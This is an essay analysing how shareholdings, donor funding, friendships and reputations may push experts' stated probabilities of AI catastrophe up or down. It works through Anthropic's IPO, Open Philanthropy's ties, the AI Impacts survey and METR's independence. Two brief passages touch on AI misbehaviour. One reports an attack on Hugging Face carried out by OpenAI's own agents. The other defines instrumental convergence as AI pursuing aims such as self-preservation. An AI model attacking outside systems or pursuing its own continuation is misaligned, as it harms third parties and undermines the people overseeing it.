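The last downward pressure on stated probabilities has less to do with price. People who build AI need to justify continuing to build it, to themselves and to others. Someone who publicly gave a 90% chance of extinction while training a larger model would be asked why they were continuing. Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public but admit in private that they are afraid, according to Money.it's *Oltre il 10% di probabilità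 che l'AI uccida tutti* (2026). If he is right, lab employees' published figures are too low. But outsiders can't check the private conversations he described, and he was campaigning for a slowdown.

Anthropic's founders argue that if others will build extremely powerful AI anyway, it is better for people who fear the consequences to be among the builders. The argument holds even if the probability of catastrophe is quite high, provided that most of the danger would exist without Anthropic. It is weaker at 90%, where stopping everyone looks more urgent than taking part.

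The most convenient figure for a lab may therefore lie in the middle, high enough to show that it takes the risk seriously and to support some regulation, but low enough to justify carrying on. The earlier formula for a biased report assumed that every extra percentage point was worth the same to the speaker, which is probably wrong for lab employees. The clustering of published figures is weak evidence that interests produced it. Hubinger's figure is above 10%, Elon Musk's goes up to 20% and Dario Amodei's is 25%, but Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company, says 10% to 20%. The figures also refer to different things. Axios quotes Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

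### An employee with $10 million in shares

Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and is deciding whether to publish a warning. A pause in AI development would cut the value of the shares by half, or $5 million. If the warning makes a pause 1 percentage point more likely, it costs the employee an expected $50,000. If it also makes the company look more powerful and raises its valuation by 0.1%, the employee gains $10,000. The net expected loss is $40,000, which gives the employee a financial reason to keep quiet or state a lower probability.

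The net effect is S × (v − L × d), where S is the value of the shares, v is the proportional rise in the valuation, L is the share of the value that a pause would destroy, and d is the increase in the probability of a pause. The table keeps the guess for L at one half and varies the guesses for v and d. The last column applies the same guesses to a founder with $24 billion in shares.

| Pause becomes likelier by | Valuation rises by | Net effect on $10 million | Net effect on $24 billion |
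|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.1% | −$40,000 | −$96 million |
| 1 percentage point | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.1% | +$5,000 | +$12 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.01% | −$4,000 | −$9.6 million |

Whether a public warning helps or hurts a shareholder financially depends on how much it raises the chance of a pause and how much it adds to the company's value. Nobody has good evidence for either guess. A single post would rarely make a pause a full percentage point more likely, but it would also rarely add 0.1% to the value of a trillion-dollar company, which is at least $1 billion. A larger stake increases the size of the gain or loss but doesn't determine which it is. A founder's warning may also have more influence than an employee's, which would change the guesses.

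A larger dollar amount does not necessarily mean a stronger temptation. In the first row, the employee and the founder each lose 0.4% of their shares' value, and the founder would still have more money than anyone could easily spend. So we should not assume that the founder's stated probability is 2,400 times as distorted as the employee's.

The assumption that a pause would halve the value of the shares is also a guess. If a pause stopped only the training of new models, a company with one of the best existing models could keep selling it without being overtaken. Its shares might then lose much less than half their value.

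The dates on which employees can sell also matter. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026, according to International Business Times. The employee in the example could therefore sell $1 million of shares on the first day. If the excitement from a warning faded within a few weeks, the 0.1% rise would be worth only about $1,000, while a pause in the following year would reduce the value of all the shares still unsold. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. These restrictions strengthen the downward push on stated probabilities relative to the upward one, though a warning that permanently improved the company's reputation would still benefit everyone who kept their shares.

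### Hubinger's estimate and the charge of fear marketing

Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how AI systems might go wrong and tests safeguards. On September 9, 2026, he wrote in reply to Coxon's farewell posts on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

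Financial Express stressed that this was his own assessment, not a company forecast, and that he later described the risk from current models as low. He worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems design their own successors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reported that a colleague, Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, also said AI could cause extinction within the next few years. Marks blamed commercial incentives and competition with less careful developers for keeping companies in the race.

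Axios reported that many people saw the post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a communications disaster or calculated marketing. Even some people who favor regulating AI found the timing suspicious. The researcher Sebastian Benthall noted in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) that the latest wave of warnings came when AI companies were about to list their shares. He added that he may benefit from the fear himself.

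Defenders replied that the belief was much older than the offering. Money.it points out that Hubinger had repeated, with a slightly different figure, what Anthropic had said since its founding in 2021. Like Krueger's testimony, this is better evidence that the danger was not invented than that the figure was not inflated. The company also had investors long before it had public shareholders. Coxon had chosen the timing by resigning, and Hubinger was replying to him.

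Another reply was that the post looked likely to hurt the sale. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that it could complicate the offering. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of scaremongering for over a year, called for the offering to wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Anyone who planned the post as an advertisement would have had to accept those risks and think that "we do not yet have a plan" was good advertising for a company known for safety. That admission is close to a *statement against interest*, a claim that one would expect to hurt the speaker if people believed it. The 10% figure is harder to classify because, in the example above, it could be profitable or costly.

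The marketing explanation of this particular post seems weak. Motivated belief is the more serious possibility, and neither reply addresses it.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the close, counting employees' options and restricted shares. Without those, it was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By November 28, Nolan was describing a value closer to $1 trillion. Part of that apparent fall may come from leaving out the options and restricted shares, which gives a value of only about $1.1 trillion even at the offer price.

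Neither side can prove much from these prices, because nobody could detect the effect of Hubinger's post among swings of hundreds of billions of dollars. The shares sold well, so his warning did not wreck the offering, but there is no sign that it raised the price. Reports of a possible $2 trillion valuation were already circulating when he posted. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers still thought up to $2 trillion was fair in early October, then cut their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances. They lowered their estimates again after technology shares fell on November 5.

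### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". People across the political spectrum share this suspicion. In Byline Times' *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026), Ahmed accused AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

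In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of advanced models for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of locking in Anthropic's dominance. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for independent evaluators inside every leading lab and an antitrust exemption so that labs could agree to slow down together. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burden, and adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said people should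 be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

The usual answer is that Amodei wants the rules to spare small companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly said regulation should put fewer obstacles in the way of young companies that do not work at the frontier. That protects a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, but not one that wants to train its own frontier model, which is the kind of rival Anthropic has most reason to fear. Developers who let anyone download their models have a further worry, because they cannot recall a model if a regulator later objects to it.

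The principles that Amodei published on November 30 would also bind Anthropic. They would let the government block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is deeply cynical about his motives. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. For a company with $70 billion of bills due within a year, a six-week delay is expensive, although outsiders can't tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

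President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves. On that view, the leaders are asking for rules that would enrich them. But the AI industry has not consistently behaved as Stigler's theory predicts. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, though they could have afforded to comply far more easily than a start-up.

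A charge of regulatory capture could be true of a rule without showing that the stated probability of catastrophe is wrong. Drug approval, for example, protects established companies as well as patients. If the rules Amodei supports would entrench Anthropic, legislators have a reason to change them, and readers have a reason to suspect that his interest pushes his estimate upward. But a very high estimate would not suit the alleged strategy, because a 10% risk supports licensing, which lets a rich company keep working, while a 90% risk supports a ban that would stop it.

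### Leaders who dismissed the warnings

People who dismiss the danger also have financial stakes, and it is easier to guess which way a chip maker's stake pushes, because labs that slow down their training will probably buy fewer chips. Forbes estimated Jensen Huang's fortune at $154.4 billion on November 9, after a one-day fall of $7.8 billion, or 4.8%, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). If most of that fortune is in Nvidia shares, a slowdown that took 5% off the share price would cost him an amount similar to that day's loss.

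In September, when he was chief executive, Huang gave a different account of his interests, saying that Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of AI and that its value would suffer otherwise (Attack of the Fanboy, *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*). An AI disaster would badly hurt chip sales, but Nvidia earns revenue from chips every quarter and the disaster might never come, so his stake in safety doesn't cancel his stake in selling chips. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, so Huang had an indirect interest in the company whose employees he was contradicting.

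Huang's 0% covers the period up to 2030, while Hubinger's figure covers a decade. Someone could accept both by thinking that the danger will arrive in the 2030s. Huang was plainly rejecting the warnings as a whole, but a listener would need his figure for the longer period to compare it with Hubinger's.

Huang also accused the companies that want a slowdown of seeking protection from liability. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", he said, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. He had a point about antitrust law, from which Amodei wanted an exemption. But he was wrong that the companies were not asking for more laws, because Amodei had been calling for mandatory testing since June.

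Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, owns more than a tenth of its shares and controls most of its votes. He gave no probability of catastrophe. Thomas reports that he rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that competition and "significant" liability already give each lab enough reason to be careful. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent to make it more secure. In *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, Barmann (2026) offers a less flattering explanation for his opposition, that Meta is behind and needs time to catch up. A coordinated slowdown would help whichever lab is ahead when it starts.

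Zuckerberg's argument also depends on how likely he thinks catastrophe is, which he didn't say. Liability can deter a company from causing harm if someone is left to sue. Meta had recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, so he knows how expensive such harm can be. But no court could award damages after human extinction. His position makes sense if he thinks extinction is extremely unlikely, and an interviewer could usefully ask him for his probability as well as his financial interests.

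### Specialized labs and large technology companies

In 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely used such differences to test the fear-marketing theory. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the industry's interests, the heads of the biggest technology companies should be among those promoting it most. Instead, he found that most of them dismissed or avoided the idea, while executives of the specialized labs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. Musk was the only current head of a large technology company whom Lovely found saying explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence.

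The table compares his findings with what the same companies' leaders said in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown.

| Company | Lovely's findings in 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said AI could cause extinction | Amodei called for slower development |
| OpenAI | The same, though Sam Altman had begun to play it down | Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" |
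| Google DeepMind | Said AI could cause extinction | Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path |
| Musk's AI company | Musk had warned for over a decade | "Dario is right" |
| Microsoft | Chief executive unworried; technology chief signed the 2023 extinction statement | AI chief Mustafa Suleyman supported discussion of AI safety |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos called the fear overhyped | Did not support an industry-wide slowdown |
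| Meta | Zuckerberg dismissive | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Nvidia | Huang said he had never worried | 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 |

The pattern mostly held, though the comparison is rough. Supporting a slowdown is not the same as assigning a high probability to extinction, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. The categories have also changed, since Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion and Musk's AI company belongs to SpaceX, which is worth nearly $2 trillion. If company size alone made leaders dismissive of the risk, Amodei and Musk should have grown quieter about it.

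A selection effect may explain more. People who feared powerful AI founded or joined labs to work on it, whereas Amazon and Nvidia chose their leaders for other reasons. Suleyman partly fits this explanation, since he co-founded DeepMind before joining Microsoft.

Lovely's comparison is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot to spread fear, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that particular companies profit from fear. Anthropic can gain staff and customers from a reputation for worrying about AI, while Nvidia sells chips to customers whether or not they are worried. Amazon is a more informative case because it owns a large part of Anthropic and would profit if fear made Anthropic more valuable, yet it declined to join the call for a slowdown. Perhaps Amazon thought a slowdown would cost its own AI and data center businesses more than its Anthropic stake would gain.

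Financial interest doesn't fully explain Altman's record either. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. By late 2023, when OpenAI was far more valuable, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. But in September 2026 Altman backed pacing while OpenAI was preparing for its own listing, when that pressure should have been even stronger. That summer's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out, may have influenced him.

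## Interests of funders, advocates, forecasters and professional skeptics

Many people who argue about AI catastrophe own no shares in an AI company but still depend on the argument for their income or reputation. Campaigners need donors, authors need readers, and a well-known skeptic would be embarrassed to change their mind. These interests can lead people to state a higher or lower probability, or to stick with one they have already stated.

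| Group | Gain from a higher figure | Gain from a lower figure | Gain from an unchanged figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy and research nonprofits | The cause looks more urgent to donors | Officials and mainstream allies are easier to win over | Existing funders stay comfortable |
| Funders | Past grants look farsighted | A pause, which would hurt any AI shares they hold, is less likely | No need to admit a mistake |
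| Forecasters and authors | Attention, and sales of alarming books | A sober reputation, and sales of reassuring books | Consistency with published work |
| Professional skeptics | More to debunk, if other people state the figure | Industry support, and more money for other problems | Consistency with a public identity |

### Charities and their donors

A charity that warns about AI will probably raise more money if donors think the danger is large. In November 2025, David Sacks, the investor who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, went much further and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion in donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student with a popular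 blog on philanthropy, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about extinction, which is what the donors fear. This is a good answer to Sacks, but it doesn't settle whether donations affect the charities' own estimates of the danger.

The probability that raises the most money is not necessarily the highest one. Suppose donors care about how much their money would reduce the probability of catastrophe, p, and the charity's work would cut the odds, p/(1 − p), by a tenth.

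| Stated probability | Probability after the charity's work | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 47.37% | 2.63 |
| 95% | 94.48% | 0.52 |
| 99% | 98.89% | 0.11 |

If a donation cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same small proportion whatever the starting probability p, it lowers the probability by roughly that proportion times p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. A charity that says 95% therefore offers these donors less than one that says 10%, and at 99% it offers about as little as at 1%. These comparisons depend heavily on the assumption of an equal cut in the odds. Real donors may also respond more to fear than to arithmetic, which would favor the highest figures.

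Advocates also need allies, and an extreme figure can put them off. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had recruited labor unions and a conservative think tank to a declaration on AI policy. These allies did not necessarily share the movement's worst fears. The institute had also funded 30 projects to produce content about AI safety. Some videos backed by groups like it show how fast AI is improving instead of discussing the direst forecasts. A campaigner who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% might reasonably leave the number out when speaking to a union.

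The history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is hard to explain by fundraising alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI that could outperform humans at any mental task. It turned to the risks of such AI in 2005, after its staff realized that superintelligence might cause human extinction, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. There was no large pool of donors for this cause at the time. People who join MIRI today, by contrast, are joining an employer that reached its conclusion long ago.

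Campos and Schiff also point out that some of the sector's concerns can only be confirmed in the future, so charities get little feedback on whether their strategies work. Donors have the same difficulty. They can count the malaria nets a health charity hands out, but they can't observe a reduction in extinction risk, so they may fund whoever shares their view of the danger.

### The dispute over AI Impacts' survey

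Critics have questioned the funding of the best-known survey of AI researchers' views. AI Impacts, a research organization, published answers from 2,778 researchers in January 2024, and half of them gave a probability of at least 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the organization had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced how the survey asked about extinction.

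Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

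Katja Grace, the lead researcher, conceded that the charge of belonging to effective altruism was "probably hard to head off". But she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction, and her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. She also thought at least one survey should ask researchers about the danger.

Dietterich's complaint about the questions is more useful than the complaint about the donors, because readers can check it and correct for it. If a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance that they would then cause extinction, the probability of extinction from such machines is 3%, whoever paid for the survey. The funding matters more for decisions that readers can't see, such as which questions the researchers dropped, or whether they would have publicized a reassuring result as widely.

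The survey's critics had interests too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Her point about sampling seems fair, even though including those conferences would have given more weight to researchers in her own field and her employer distributes AI models.

### Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Weiss-Blatt calls it "by far" the largest donor to work on AI's existential risks.

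Open Philanthropy had links to Anthropic's founders before the company existed. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021.

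In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and that Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior staff, sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would promote a licensing system that favored OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees congressional ethics investigations, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

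Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, called the suspicion of financial motives "misguided". He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the proposed rules would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake in the company, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

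The argument continued after the transfer. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as one possible outside evaluator for AI companies. Bass (2026), in a post on X, alleged that METR "cannot afford to disrupt" Anthropic's growth because the foundation behind METR's funding holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic's shares. He also alleged that the same money pays for alarming journalism, so that Anthropic's success funds both the coverage that raises fear and the evaluator proposed in response.

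Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the accusation without checking it and included several replies. Moskovitz said that his foundation held all the shares and that they brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. METR refuses money from AI companies, although the companies give it free use of their models.

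Bass's figure is an upper limit, because Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. His claim that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did also looks exaggerated, since the tax filing of Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, lists hundreds of public stocks.

But Moskovitz's reply deals only with personal gain. Coefficient expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026, so $7.7 billion of shares would pay for almost four years of grants at that rate. People who want to do good with a foundation's money still want the foundation to have more of it. If they think a pause would cut the value of the shares, they have a reason to state a lower probability or prefer milder policies, which is the opposite of the alarm that Bass describes.

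The Next Web argues more broadly that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's founders and employees have promised to donate much of their wealth, and many safety groups hope to receive some of it.

### Funders and the people they pay

A funder that owns no shares still has past decisions to defend. Berger told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety "have aged really well and look quite prescient". He had grounds for saying so, since OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient, to help analyze the attack on Hugging Face. But a funder that has spent a decade building a field would find it painful to conclude that the risk was 0.1% all along.

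Researchers who depend on a funder with its own view of the risk may expect it to judge them by that view. Suppose a director thinks her organization's $2 million grant has an 80% chance of renewal if her stated probability of catastrophe is close to the funder's, and a 70% chance if it is much higher or lower. Stating a probability far from the funder's would then cost her organization an expected $200,000, even if nobody at the foundation ever mentioned a number.

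RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Levine said that many grantees did not share Open Philanthropy's concerns about catastrophe. Employees can still guess what a donor would like to read, even if rules like RAND's stop the donor from editing a report.

Donors tend to fund people who already agree with them, so a recipient's agreement with a donor is weak evidence of pressure. But if one foundation picked ten researchers partly because they took the risk seriously, their estimates deserve less weight than those of ten researchers chosen without regard to their views.

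The same problem arises in journalism. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the reporter who wrote a story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits. The company was frustrated with the funding, not the reporting. Coefficient supplied most of Tarbell's money as of 2025, though Tarbell does not let donors control its coverage.

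### Who pays for reassurance

The best-documented dispute about money on the other side concerns Leading the Future, a political fund that spends heavily against candidates who want to regulate AI, and its nonprofit sister organization, Build American AI. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers, including her, deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that Chinese AI is a threat.

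Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, reports that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who works for an industry watchdog, connected Build American AI to an X account called "Doomers are dumb" and to "John Doomer", an account that posed as a violent opponent of AI. It also reports that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

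The two sides disagree most about whether OpenAI backs the campaign. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names the company as a funder in its title. OpenAI told WIRED that it had provided no "funding or any other support". Its president, Greg Brockman, had given Leading the Future $25 million, but OpenAI says he acted in a personal capacity. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the fund but says he is not involved in running it. In June, Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI denied it again.

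OpenAI's denial that it funds the group may well be literally true, but a viewer who heard only the denial would be badly misled, because OpenAI's president is one of the group's major donors. Lovely has an interest too, since he opened the article by promoting a talk about his forthcoming book. The dispute is also about a campaign against regulation, and nothing in it shows that a skeptic lowered a stated probability for money.

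Academic skeptics more often compete with safety researchers for grants and attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write a White House document on AI rights, told Politico that people in Washington feel they get "one shot" before Congress loses interest in a technology. If so, every hearing about extinction takes a chance to be heard away from researchers who study discrimination or privacy. Those researchers gain if legislators think extinction is unlikely, though they may still be right about what Congress should do first.

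Consultants could have an interest in stating either a high or a low probability. One who helps hospitals install AI systems will find it harder to sell to nervous clients, while one who audits AI systems for hidden dangers may get more business from them. An audience told only that someone "advises companies on AI" would not know whether to adjust that person's estimate up or down.

Public debunkers have odder incentives. Weiss-Blatt has written the newsletter AI Panic since 2023. Such a newsletter depends on a continuing supply of alarming predictions from other people, so its author gains when their estimates rise and would lose a great deal by coming to agree with them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, also wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so changing their minds would be awkward for them too.

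### Forecasters, authors and the arguments that survive

Publishing a book about AI risk makes it harder for an author to change position. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called theirs *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and would find it hard to announce a year later that superintelligent AI, if built, had only a 20% chance of killing everyone. (The title is conditional, so they could still lower their overall figure if they came to expect that nobody would build it.) Someone who has written a reassuring book would find it just as hard to raise their estimate. In both cases the interest mainly discourages changing the figure, so it is a good sign when an author has moved it in the less convenient direction after new evidence.

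Forecasting groups gain attention from surprising figures, but they have a reputation for accuracy to protect. Nuño Sempere, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explained in a January 2023 essay why he distrusted very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. One reason he gave was selection among arguments, since a small, clever community had spent years producing arguments that AI would be catastrophic and no comparable community had spent as much effort on the arguments against.

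Suppose there are ten good arguments for and ten against expecting an AI catastrophe, each strong enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. Believers have found eight of theirs, and the few skeptics who looked have found two. A reader who starts at 10% and fairly weighs all the published arguments will end at 56%. If both sides had searched equally hard, the reader would have stayed at 10%.

A similar filter can operate on people. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes how unconvinced people drop out at different steps of a long argument, until only believers finish it. If 30% of the remaining readers give up at each of five steps, 168 out of 1,000 will reach the end. They will all agree, and they can truthfully say that their critics have not engaged with the whole case. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* adds that this is especially dangerous when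 the arguments are qualitative, as they mostly are for AI risk, because the people who remain have few measurements to check their views against.

Sempere also worried about the community's habits of thought and about long chains of reasoning built from vague concepts. A community organized around a danger could push estimates up, because high figures make members feel that their work matters and newcomers who find the danger exaggerated have little reason to stay. Sempere still thought the risk was important, but objected to treating catastrophe as nearly certain.

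One reply to Sempere is that selection affects true beliefs as well as false ones. Biologists have studied the case for evolution far more thoroughly than creationists have, and the biologists are right. Another is that people may drop out for bad reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance may make people complacent, as this reply suggests, but the survey fits Sempere's account about as well, since people who find the topic unconvincing may not study it.

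Another reply is that social pressure also pushes estimates down. An academic or government adviser who says 70% risks sounding like a crank, so the pressure toward high figures may be confined to groups where such figures are normal. The supply of counterarguments has also improved. Grace, whose organization received money from effective altruists, wrote some of them, and the AI industry now has plenty of money to fund more. Sempere's account remains a strong reason to distrust a figure of 80% or more that rests mainly on agreement within one community. It is a weaker reason to distrust a figure such as 10%, which many people outside that community also give.

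### Friends or money

Some critics of Open Philanthropy, echoing the economist Bryan Caplan, think that friendship is often a worse conflict of interest than money. This is plausible, because an investor can sell shares quickly, while someone who publicly calls a friend's company reckless may have to keep seeing that friend. Karnofsky has similarly written that he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, even if she gave up all her shares.

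An organization that refuses AI companies' money can still have social ties to them. METR says that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR for disclosing this but argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally count as conflicted. Gyges makes a good case that METR is not independent in the sense expected of an accountant, though whether friendship has altered any of METR's findings is a separate question.

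The contrast between Anthropic's founders and Jensen Huang somewhat supports Caplan's view, since all of them have enormous fortunes tied to AI but only the founders came from a circle of people worried about it. However, people choose their friends partly because of what they already believe, and Huang's financial interests differ from the founders', so the comparison can't isolate the effect of friendship.

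A better test would follow the same people while only one of their interests changes. Anthropic's employees can now begin to sell their shares while keeping the same friends. If their stated probabilities changed after they sold, relative to those of colleagues who kept their shares, that would suggest money had influenced their estimates. Friendship would seem the more important influence if the estimates changed mainly when people left their old social circle. Someone would have to record the estimates beforehand, and people who sell early may differ from those who wait.

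The direction of a social bias is no easier to guess than that of a financial one. A friend at Anthropic who is frightened of AI may raise a person's estimate of the danger, while affection for that friend makes the person less critical of Anthropic. Social ties might therefore distort judgments about which company is careful more than estimates of how likely catastrophe is.

The public can look up the size of a grant but generally can't tell whether the person who recommended it is a close friend of the recipient. Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house in 2017 but stopped publishing such relationships by default that August, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees, and removed most of the old disclosures, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient Giving still requires staff who investigate grants to list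 their partners, close friends and mentors internally, and its lawyers can ask them to withdraw from a decision.

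## Writing the disclosure

Someone disclosing their interests alongside a probability needs to specify the claim, list the interests, give the size of each, explain which way it might push the figure, date the statement, and place the disclosure where people will quote the figure. The claim comes first because an interest can favor one version of a probability over another.

### Fixing the claim

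A complete claim has an event, a date and a condition. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026), an August round-up for ARY News, listed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction in the next 30 years beside Dario Amodei's 25%, which had no date and was not specifically for extinction.

The date alone can change a figure a lot. If the risk were spread evenly over Hinton's 30 years, the probability for one decade would be 1 − (1 − p)^(1/3), so his 10% to 20% would become about 3.5% to 7%. Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" covers a single decade, so he may be much more pessimistic than Hinton although their numbers look alike. But Hinton may not think the risk is evenly spread, and only he can say. Speakers should therefore give the date themselves and not leave readers to convert.

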